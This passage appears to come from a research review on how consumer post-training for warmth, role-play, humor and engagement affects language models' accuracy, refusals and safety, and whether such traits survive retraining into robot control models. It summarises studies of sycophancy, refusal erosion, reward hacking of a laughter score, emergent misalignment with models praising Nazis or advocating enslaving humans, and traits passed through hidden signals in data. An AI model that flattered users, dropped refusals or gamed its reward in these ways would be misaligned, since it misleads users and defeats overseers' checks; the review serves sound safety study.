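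The gain in approval seems real, since human raters preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The cause of the extra falsehoods is less certain, because El and Zou compared the trained models only with untrained ones. Training another set on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from fine-tuning itself. The experiment makes it plausible that rewarding popularity erodes truthfulness, but the effect is small in absolute terms and does not appear in every case.

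### Warmth and wrong answers

The evidence on warmth is stronger, partly because it has the kind of control that the audience experiment lacks. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to keep each answer's meaning and facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: two Llama models, Mistral-Small, a Qwen model and GPT-4o. The models learned only to imitate warm answers, with no reward for pleasing anyone.

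All five became less accurate. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, from starting error rates of 4% to 35%. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points is above the average for all four tasks, so 7.43 is the better guide to the typical effect.

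The gap between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| A sentence expressing sadness | 11.9 |
| A sentence expressing admiration or deference | 5.2 |
| A sentence about high or low stakes | 7.4 |
| A wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France | 11.0 |

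The increase for wrong beliefs is what the study's title calls sycophancy. It could matter for a planner that relies on what a person says about its surroundings, although the experiment did not test planning. Adding sentences about stakes did not change the gap, which is discouraging for developers who hope a warm model will be more careful when told that the answer matters. However, that figure combines high and low stakes, so it is only a rough test of whether this happens.

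Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models gave shorter answers, but the increase was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics also stayed about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A robot maker who chose a chat model by such scores would probably not notice the problem.

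In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' errors. Comparing the warm and cold copies of a model is close to the ideal comparison between consumer and plain post-training, because the copies share a starting model, a set of conversations and a training method. However, the researchers measured wrong answers instead of unsafe actions, and neither copy went on to control training.

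A warm system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. When users stated wrong beliefs, it lowered accuracy by up to 14 points for Qwen and up to 12 for the larger Llama. If a company runs one service for both products, a shared warm prompt could therefore make the model somewhat less accurate even if the company never trained it for warmth.

The study does not show how large the effect is in commercial products. Laboratories use longer and more elaborate post-training, which might reward accuracy as well as warmth. But the study's training conversations were fairly ordinary, and a companion app might train on much more emotional ones.

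### Role-play and refusals

Some consumer products go beyond a warm tone and train a model to play a particular character. To measure how this affects refusals, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on 95 characters and gave each resulting model the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test set. The original model refused all but about 8 of the requests (98.46% refused), while the average role-play model refused all but about 131 (74.78% refused).

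The paper calls this number "safety", but it measures only the refusal of harmful text requests. A model could refuse every request for bomb instructions and still misjudge a stopping distance. The result is relevant to controlling machines mainly because a planner also has to refuse some orders.

Refusal rates varied widely by character. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests. The Gaston model, based on the villain of Disney's *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. The Stephen Hawking model refused 88.9%, and the Queen Catherine model 94%. Because the training method was the same each time, differences in the characters' dialogue must account for much of this spread. But Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on the same amount of neutral dialogue, so it is unclear how much of the average fall in refusals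 comes from fine-tuning in general. Earlier research they cite found that even harmless training data can weaken refusals.

Role-play training reduced refusals, but warmth training did not. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm and original models refused AdvBench requests at similar rates. One likely reason is that they deliberately included refusals as one of six equally common types of training conversation, so the models were still being trained to refuse while they were trained to be warm. If this explanation is right, much of the damage depends on what developers leave out of the persona data, which they can fix.

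Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy that works by controlling drift. It first identifies the training examples most likely to weaken safety. They run the original model with a prompt describing the character, and again with a prompt that also contains unsafe instructions. For each example, they calculate two scores:

s_role = log( π_role(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

s_unsafe = log( π_unsafe(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

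Each score measures how much its prompt raises the probability of the example's answer. If the unsafe prompt raises it more than the character prompt does, they flag the example as one where drift looks dangerous. They then train on all the examples, but apply the usual training objective's KL penalty only to the flagged ones, to keep the model's answers there close to the original model's.

They tested the remedy on ten characters and three models. The refusal rates below are averages over three sets of harmful requests. The role-play score measures how closely the model's answers match reference answers.

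| Model | Refusals: original | Refusals: ordinary role-play training | Refusals: with the remedy | Role-play score: original / ordinary / remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% | 21.5 / 26.6 / 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% | 18.8 / 26.4 / 26.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% | 19.9 / 28.6 / 28.7 |

The remedy recovered more than half of the lost refusals in each model and barely affected role-play, but no model returned to its original refusal level. The flagging step may matter less than the paper suggests. When the researchers applied the penalty to randomly chosen examples instead, Llama's refusal rate still rose from 73.0% to 82.9%, about 70% of the full method's gain. Random choice lowered the role-play score by about a point, so selecting examples seems to help with both goals. A developer without time to select examples could still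 get much of the benefit from a plain drift penalty.

The researchers tested only small models, none above 9 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether a much larger model would lose as many refusals.

### Humor: almost no evidence beyond the jokes

Humor matters here because companies advertise it, as with Grok's launch. Very little published research examines how humor training affects the rest of a model. Most humor research evaluates whether the jokes are good or offensive.

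*Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) shows how hard it is to train for humor at all. Two models chatted while doing an office task together, such as sorting a supply closet, and one of them sometimes teased or complained. A third model predicted how a listener would react. The model being trained earned more reward when the predicted chance of laughter was higher, and it also earned reward for staying on topic and not repeating itself.

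The laughter score was easy to inflate. Adding "Haha!" to a reply multiplied the predicted chance of laughter by about 580. Larson found this through deliberate tests and removed most such cues from the text given to the third model.

In the final training run, the overall score rose by 0.0903, but its humor component rose by only 0.0092, below the target of 0.015 that Larson had set in advance. Two repeat evaluations also fell short. The overall score is called "certified retention", but it does not measure whether users come back. The study does not examine how humor training affects other kinds of reasoning. To measure such side effects, researchers would first need a model that training had clearly made funnier, and this model's humor score barely rose.

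*HumorGen* (2026) instead fine-tunes a smaller model on the candidate jokes that a language model ranks highest, so the training signal is again one model's preferences.

Offensive content has received more attention. For *Engagement Undermines Safety*, Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) gave six models 10,000 joke openings and collected their punchlines. Automated judges scored stereotypical or toxic jokes 10 to 21% higher for humor than other jokes. When the researchers told the models to imitate famous comedians, the share of jokes that a classifier labeled toxic rose from 71% to 76%. A language model acting as judge put the same shares at 35% and 39%. The increase is more believable than the exact percentages because both methods found it, while their estimates of how many jokes were toxic differed widely.

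Dogra and colleagues did not train any model to be funnier, but their result suggests that such training might select for offensive jokes. If these jokes score higher, a reward for funniness will favor them, just as the engagement reward favored the answer without a warning. This is a reason to expect ruder text, but it is hard to predict braking or grasping from it.

I know of one partial exception to the lack of tests on other tasks.

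*HumorReject* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained two models to answer harmful requests with harmless jokes and then tested their general knowledge. Scores on 500 questions rose from 58.0% to 60.8% for one model and from 49.8% to 50.2% for the other, differences small enough to be chance. However, half of the training examples taught the models to answer ordinary requests without jokes. The result shows that a model can learn to joke in one situation without losing knowledge, but it does not show what happens when a model learns to joke everywhere.

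The effects of humor training on planning or control remain untested, and intuition is a poor substitute for experiments. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) found that machine-learning researchers who read ordinary-looking training data could identify its side effect in only 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. There is not enough evidence to be confident that humor training is harmful or that it is safe.

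### Post-training that makes models safer

Post-training can also make a model safer or more accurate. It produced the refusals that role-play training weakened and the reward signal that had restrained GPT-4o's sycophancy. In the warmth study, cold training reduced one model's errors.

Better training data may make warmth less of a problem. In later experiments on four models, generic warmth training made the models easier to talk into producing harmful answers. This was unexpected, because refusal rates had not changed in the earlier study. Training on conversations in which a warm, calming assistant responds to a disagreeable user reduced this weakness while keeping the warmth. Generic warmth data may teach a model that being kind means going along with the user, whereas these conversations separate the two.

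An older paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), compared models with and without the usual safety training in simulated, text-based wargames. In each game, one language model made the decisions for all eight invented nations. On each turn, it chose actions for each nation from a list that ranged from peaceful negotiation to a nuclear strike. GPT-4-Base, the only one of the five models that had not gone through ordinary post-training, chose the most violent actions considerably more often than the others.

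That comparison favors post-training, but it is a weak test of safety training. GPT-4-Base lacked instruction-following training as well as safety training, so some of its strikes may reflect a poor grasp of the game. It was also the only base model in the study, and all five models are now several generations old. All four post-trained models also escalated conflicts, in ways that the researchers found hard to predict.

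## How a trained trait reaches contexts it was not trained on

Training for warmth or role-play changes how a model answers people in chat. Controlling a machine involves different inputs and outputs, so a trait matters there only if it spreads beyond its training data. Researchers have found three ways this can happen. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on many unrelated subjects. In context confusion, behavior that is right in one setting appears in another where it is wrong. In subliminal learning, one model picks up another's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait.

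In this research, "misaligned" roughly means harmful, deceptive or contrary to human values. The evidence comes from text answers, though one study also looked at images. None of it involves a machine's actions.

### Narrow bad data and broad bad behavior

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no mention of it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to score the answers for harm. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original gave none. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. With GPT-4.1, the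 rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

Models fine-tuned on insecure code also misbehaved in contexts unrelated to coding. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the effect. Models trained on the same insecure code also stayed normal if the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example to teach a class. The difference therefore probably lies in what the code implies about the assistant that wrote it. An assistant seems malicious if it slips a security hole into a stranger's program, but not if the user requested one.

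The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests. A company that tested such a model only for refusals could therefore miss the problem.

The effect was stronger when a test question resembled the training data. Asking for answers in a Python template raised the rate of misaligned answers in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed unaffected. Planners often produce function calls or other structured output, so a persona trained on ordinary chat might show up less in that format than in conversation, though the study did not include a planner.

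Emergent misalignment can occur without consumer post-training. Betley and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on insecure code. The trained model answered every question with code, so they placed their questions inside a programming task. It then gave misaligned answers at a high rate, unlike the same base model trained on secure code. A control team that starts from a clean base model could therefore cause the same problem with its own bad data, with or without a chat product.

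### Persona features inside the model

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. It first showed that the effect also arises from training data other than code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each, and every field produced broad misalignment. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

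The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, of which only a few are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. They compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training and selected 1,000 of 2.1 million features whose activity had risen. To find out which ones affected behavior, they changed the model's activity directly:

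h ← h + λv

Here h is the activity at one point in the text, v is the feature's direction, and λ sets the strength and sign of the change. The feature with the strongest effect, named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. These two results are much better evidence that the feature is a cause of misalignment than a correlation would be.

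In Wang and colleagues' explanation, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whichever of the model's characters makes such advice more likely, and that character's other habits come with it. This fits the persona account of Marks and colleagues. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds some support. In its experiments, adding one internal direction to an otherwise unmodified model raised misalignment in proportion to the amount added, while the answers stayed fluent.

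Training with rewards can produce the same result as training on example answers. The OpenAI team used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, and it became broadly misaligned. In its reasoning, it sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy" persona. A reward contains far less information than a written answer, so the character was probably already available in the model. This is relevant to engagement tuning, which also uses rewards.

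Misalignment appeared when wrong answers reached 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. The toxic-persona feature became more active at 5%, when the ordinary tests still showed no misalignment.

### Harmless tastes with harmful side effects

Training can cause misalignment even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in music, architecture and similar subjects. A typical answer might praise out-of-tune recorder solos. The trained model gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9% of the standard test questions.

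Training on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, led to much less misalignment, so having opinions alone was not enough to cause the misalignment. Woodruff had earlier noticed that misaligned models tended to favor unpopular art and music, which suggests that the model associates such tastes with an unpleasant character. The result also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

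The unpopular-preference data are the closest of all the emergent-misalignment data to what a company might use to give a chatbot a personality. A designer could easily regard odd musical taste as harmless. However, the experiment's data contained only unpopular preferences, while a consumer model also learns from many ordinary, helpful answers. The experiment shows that a harmless-looking trait can have harmful side effects, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in a commercial product.

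### What the critics dispute

Most critics accept that emergent misalignment occurs. They dispute how broad it is, what causes it and how well researchers measure it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread of bad behavior is ordinary generalization from the training data. For each test question, they measured how far the original model's internal representation lay from the average training question:

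distance = 1 − cos(h, c)

Here h represents the test question, c is the average for the training questions, and cos measures how closely their directions agree. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmful answers after training averaged −0.73, so questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. Each model's figure comes from the layer where the correlation was strongest, which overstates the average, but the pattern held across many layers.

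Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. If this pattern extends to machines, a chat persona should affect a planner that talks with people more than a controller that reads sensors and outputs joint positions. This is an inference, since all 12 settings used text.

The same paper disputes the persona explanation. Harmful answers were consistently related to distance after fine-tuning, but not when an evil system prompt produced them. The internal direction behind misalignment also differed between datasets. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction lowered misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

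These results are good evidence against the idea that a model switches completely to one general evil character. They are weaker evidence against persona features, because a system prompt is present for every question, whereas a trained character might become active mainly on questions that resemble its training data. Both accounts could be partly right, with distance from the training data affecting where the behavior appears and persona features affecting what form it takes.

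Researchers also dispute how easily good data reverse the effect. Wang and colleagues reported that 120 examples of secure code reduced an insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and sound financial advice. At first, about 40 sound examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice had little effect. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could make the model misaligned again, so the length difference had caused its apparent resistance. The experiment covered only one model.

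*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) also found incomplete recovery after training three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong trivia answers and then on the correct ones. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the largest model scored 0.80 after the wrong answers and 0.18 after the correct ones. The average for all three sizes was 0.71 after the wrong answers and 0.43 after the correct ones. These scores count only the worst of ten answers to each question, so they exaggerate how harmful the models usually are, but they are useful for detecting harmful behavior that remains after retraining. The two smaller models' ratings of their own harmfulness fell more than their measured harm did, which makes such self-ratings a poor test of recovery.

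*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies in this area use vague concepts, fragile datasets and too few causal tests. Misalignment rates can change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge model or threshold. Fine-tuning can also just make a model less capable, and its confused answers may look malicious.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues addressed several of these complaints with a benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026). They tested eight open models after training on each of 13 datasets, using 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content. They excluded items from the same field as the training data and checked whether the models had become less capable. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on good answers to the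 same prompts, which showed almost no effect.

They express each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the shift is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. The table gives the average shift across the datasets for five of the models, and the change in their scores on ordinary ability tests.

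| Model | All behaviors | Sycophancy | Deception | Dangerous content | Ability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.438 | 0.641 | 0.643 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.127 | 0.446 | 0.275 | −1.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.005 | 0.583 | 0.105 | −5.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.011 | 0.425 | 0.032 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

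Most of these models therefore show emergent misalignment, but its extent varies widely. Ministral's high score may partly reflect its loss of ability. Qwen3.8 was almost unaffected, possibly because the training method adjusted the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers. It is too early to conclude that newer models are safe.

The separate scores also show a weakness in the usual eight test questions. Two models could give the same share of misaligned answers to those questions and still differ a lot in which behaviors had changed. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on the usual questions even though discrimination had shifted by 0.18. The questions were especially poor at predicting deception and sycophancy. This matters for machine control because a planner that tells its operator what the operator wants to hear could be dangerous even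 if it gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. But each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so small differences between models may not replicate.

### Context confusion

Emergent misalignment usually comes from training on bad, or at least strange, data. But in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) used training data in which every answer was appropriate.

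The experiments covered three domains, with 1,000 training pairs and 1,000 test questions in each, all written by GPT-5.6 Sol. For gender equality, the training answers covered topics such as animal breeding, where selecting by sex is normal, and the test questions were about people. For privacy, the models learned to recommend keeping or sharing research data and open-source code, and the test questions involved sensitive data, such as app users' data. For physical safety, the training answers gave factual descriptions of risky acts, such as animals jumping from high cliffs in a documentary, and the test questions were about human safety.

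A judge model flagged misaligned training answers, generally fewer than 1%, and the researchers removed them. They then fine-tuned four open chat models. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before and after training on the matching domain.

| Model | Gender equality | Privacy | Physical safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.6 → 34.4 | 1.0 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.6 → 29.2 | 0.2 → 15.3 | 6.3 → 17.0 |
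| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.0 → 43.6 | 2.4 → 31.2 | 25.8 → 31.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4 → 51.1 | 2.2 → 28.2 | 20.9 → 27.2 |

Across the four models, misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. The increases in misaligned answers on physical safety look modest for the Llama models, but the comparison with the original models may understate them. Training Llama-3-8B on the gender or privacy data reduced its misaligned physical-safety answers to 11.7% and 10.4%, respectively. The copy trained on risky acts gave more than twice as many as either of these.

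The explanation begins with how a network stores its input. Each question becomes a list of numbers, h, which a layer multiplies by its weights W. If training changes the weights by ΔW, the layer's output for that question changes by

change = h ΔW

The same ΔW applies to every question. If a question about choosing a hen and a question about choosing an employee have similar structures, their h values are similar, and training on one also changes the answer to the other. Bakman and colleagues found that the training and test questions had similar representations and that training shifted them in similar ways.

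They also tested whether these shifts caused the behavior. When they added the average shift measured on the training questions to the original model's representations of the test questions, the model gave many more misaligned answers than when they added a random change. They also trained models while making the representations of the training and test questions less alike. Misalignment fell in most settings, and the models still learned most of the intended material.

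General safety tests missed the effect because it was narrow. Llama-3-8B trained on the gender data gave misaligned answers to 51.1% of the gender-equality questions but only 1.8% of the standard emergent-misalignment questions. Scores on two other general benchmarks also changed little. The internal directions for the three domains were nearly unrelated, so a search for one general "evil" direction would probably have failed too. Rewording the test questions weakened the effect but didn't remove it, so the models were responding to more than shared words.

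Adding general safety data to the training set did not reliably help, even when safety examples outnumbered the original ones four to one. Examples from the affected domain worked much better. For privacy, adding about 50 appropriate answers about sensitive data to the 1,000 original examples brought misalignment back to its starting level. Placing appropriate examples in the prompt also removed nearly all of the effect in most cases. A general instruction to pay attention to context had mixed results and sometimes made things worse. Both effective remedies require the developer to know in advance which contexts are vulnerable.

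The researchers designed the main experiments to make confusion likely by pairing each training example with a similar test question. They also looked for the effect in Dolly, an existing set of instructions and answers. They selected 391 examples in which the model picks one option from a list, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. After training on these, models gave more misaligned answers to questions such as which group of job applicants to avoid. Random Dolly examples had a smaller effect. The problem can therefore arise from ordinary data, although all four models were small (8 billion parameters or fewer).

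### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning concerns what happens when one model learns from another's output. Companies commonly use large models to write training data for smaller or newer ones.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed everything except correctly formatted numbers and kept 10,000 examples. After training on these examples, a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Training on numbers from a model without the owl prompt had no such effect.

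Misalignment passed between models in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, had it write number sequences, and removed sequences containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A new copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining sequences gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time. In a more realistic test, the misaligned model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment, and a model trained on them still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time. Control models gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time in both tests.

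Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the two models usually need a common starting point. The idea is easiest to follow for a student that takes one small step towards matching its teacher's outputs, with squared error as the measure of mismatch. Both models start with the same weights. The teacher's own training has already moved its weights by a small amount a. The student's step is then approximately

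Δθ = η Jᵀ J a

Here η is the step size, and J records how the model's outputs on the training text change as each weight changes. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's earlier change is

a · Δθ = η ‖J a‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the text is about, and almost always moves at least slightly towards it. If the student started from different weights, its J would describe a different network, and the overlap could be positive or negative. The theorem covers only one small step, so the size of the effect after full training has to be measured by experiment.

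*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation in terms of internal structure. A preference for owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates, and the student picks up the preference from those numbers only if its network links them to owls in the same way the teacher's does.

Experiments mostly support this. Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer between copies of the same model and between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their starting weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models through numbers.

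However, the teacher and student do not strictly need a common starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran many tests on small base models, most with 160 million parameters. They counted a run as clear transfer if the student was more likely than every control model to name the teacher's animal.

| Relation between teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median increase in those runs, in percentage points |
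|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits could transfer between different models, but the effect was usually much weaker. It may be stronger when the data cover many subjects in ordinary language, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that such data can transmit traits across models.

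If a company post-trains one copy of a base model as a funny chatbot and another as a robot planner, training the planner on example plans written by the chatbot could pass on part of the chatbot's persona, even after the company removes every joke. The two copies share a base model, so they resemble the case in the top row of the table. Plans written by another company's model would probably pass on less of that model's persona. Long control training might also weaken the effect by moving the planner's weights away from the shared starting point, but these studies did not test that.

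Training on text can change how a model handles images. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) trained a vision-language model only on number sequences from teacher models with various favorite things. In 53 of the 56 resulting student models, the internal representations of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's favorite. For animals and colors, the average movement was about 5% of the distance between pictures of the favorite and pictures of other things in its category. When an image generator used a student to read its prompts, it also drew the teacher's favorite animal somewhat more often. VLAs are usually built from vision-language models, so text training could also affect a robot model's vision.

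The students mainly picked up the teacher's topic, not its attitude. Students of a cat-hating teacher named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. If personas behave similarly, a chatbot might pass on a preoccupation with a subject more easily than its attitude towards it, which would make the effect on a machine hard to predict from the chatbot's character.

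### Which route fits humor and engagement tuning

None of these studies trained a model to be funny, so applying their findings to humor is an inference. Context confusion seems to be the most relevant explanation. A good joke is appropriate in a comedy exchange, just as selecting by sex is appropriate in animal breeding. A chatbot might learn to answer a dare by raising the stakes, which is harmless when the dare is imaginary. A passenger who tells a car "bet you can't make this light" is using similar wording. If the model represents the two requests similarly, the playful response could carry over to the car, and general safety tests might show nothing unusual.

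Training on some kinds of humor could instead cause emergent misalignment. Of the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o, six related to sarcasm or to similar styles such as scathing reviews. In chat data, three of the six were most active on instructions to behave as a sarcastic assistant. Adding the feature for sarcasm and satire could also make the model's answers factually wrong. Training on sarcastic bad advice would probably strengthen such features, but training on gentle wordplay might not, so it would be a mistake to treat all humor as one kind of data.

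If users reward agreement with false beliefs, the training data for engagement tuning contain bad answers, and emergent misalignment becomes a serious possibility. One of the 13 datasets that Domingues and colleagues used contained sycophantic answers, and training on it shifted the measured behaviors by an average of 0.33. But that dataset was ready-made, not the result of rewarding models for real users' approval. El and Zou's experiment was closer to engagement tuning, but it measured falsehoods in the same kinds of messages the models were trained to write, so it did not test whether the behavior spreads to unrelated tasks.

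Many traits that users reward are harmless in chat, such as readily changing a plan or keeping warnings short. Context confusion again seems more likely here, because readily changing a plan can be wrong when the plan concerns a moving vehicle.

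## What carries over when a chat model is retrained to produce actions

The studies of trait transfer all tested models that answer in text or help draw pictures. A robot maker must retrain such a model to output movements, usually on recordings that contain no jokes, flattery or conversation. No published study appears to have measured whether a consumer persona remains after this retraining. There is better evidence on how it affects a model's language, knowledge and recognition of hazards.

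### From answering questions to producing movements

How a developer adds actions to a vision-language model affects how much of the model's earlier training survives. One option, used in RT-2, is to represent actions as tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes text. The simplest version divides each joint's range into bins and gives each bin its own token. A newer scheme, FAST, needs fewer tokens because it first compresses a sequence of future movements, using the same kind of transform as JPEG images.

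Representing actions as tokens requires almost no new network parts, but the model has to generate the tokens one after another. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that π0-FAST, a robot model that generates actions this way, takes about 750 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card to produce one second of movement.

The other option is a separate action module, a smaller network that reads the internal activity of the backbone (the vision-language model inside the VLA). In π0, the module learns by a method called flow matching. Training mixes a recorded chunk of actions a with random noise ω:

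x = τa + (1 − τ)ω

The module takes x as input and learns to predict ω − a, the direction from the true movement to the noise. To control the robot, it starts from pure noise (τ = 0) and steps in the direction opposite to its predictions until it reaches a usable movement. This takes only a few steps, so π0 can run about 10 times per second, compared with 1.3 times for π0-FAST.

The developer must also decide which of the backbone's weights may change. Training all of them gives the most freedom to adapt the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that the network adds to them. Freezing the backbone and training only the action module would preserve everything the backbone had learned, including a persona.

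Freezing pretrained weights often reduces performance too much. Driess and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported 0% performance on real-robot tasks with a frozen backbone. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) froze only the vision encoder of PaliGemma. The resulting robot model completed an average of 0.5 of five consecutive simulated tasks, down from 3.5. But in *RoboAlign*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) froze a whole backbone and still reached 73.9% success on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They trained the action module on demonstrations of the same tasks, which probably made the job easier.

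The choice of backbone matters at least as much, because many research VLAs are built on models that never had a consumer persona. π0 and its successor π0.5 start from PaliGemma, which Google released as a base for further training, not as a chatbot. Kim and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which was post-trained to follow instructions. *LabVLA* (2026), a model for laboratory robots, also uses an instruction-tuned Qwen backbone. These two are much closer to a retrained chat model, although neither study examined the backbone's persona.

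### Knowledge that action training overwrites

Training a model to produce actions can severely damage its language ability. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compared PaliGemma with two robot models built from it. On VQAv2, a test of questions about photographs, accuracy fell from 53.8% for PaliGemma to 9.9% for π0-FAST and 8.2% for π0.5. The π0.5 result is surprising because that model was trained on ordinary image and text data alongside the robot data. When asked to describe a scene, π0.5 produced fragments such as "Kitchen pan" instead of sentences.

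The researchers then tried to restore the lost abilities without retraining either model. They subtracted PaliGemma's weights from the robot model's, layer by layer, and split each difference into separate directions:

θ_merged = θ_VLM + Σₖ αₖ σₖ uₖvₖᵀ

Each term uₖvₖᵀ is one direction in which action training moved the weights, and σₖ is the size of the move. The coefficient αₖ ranges from 0, which undoes that part of the change, to 1, which keeps it. The researchers trained only these coefficients, to preserve both descriptions and actions. For comparison, they also tried a single coefficient per layer.

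| Model | Questions about photographs | Questions about the state of objects | LIBERO tasks with varied goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 44.4% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 8.8% | 90.0% |
| Merged, one coefficient per layer | 38.2% | 43.4% | 2.9% |
| Merged, one coefficient per direction | 48.7% | 32.3% | 88.1% |

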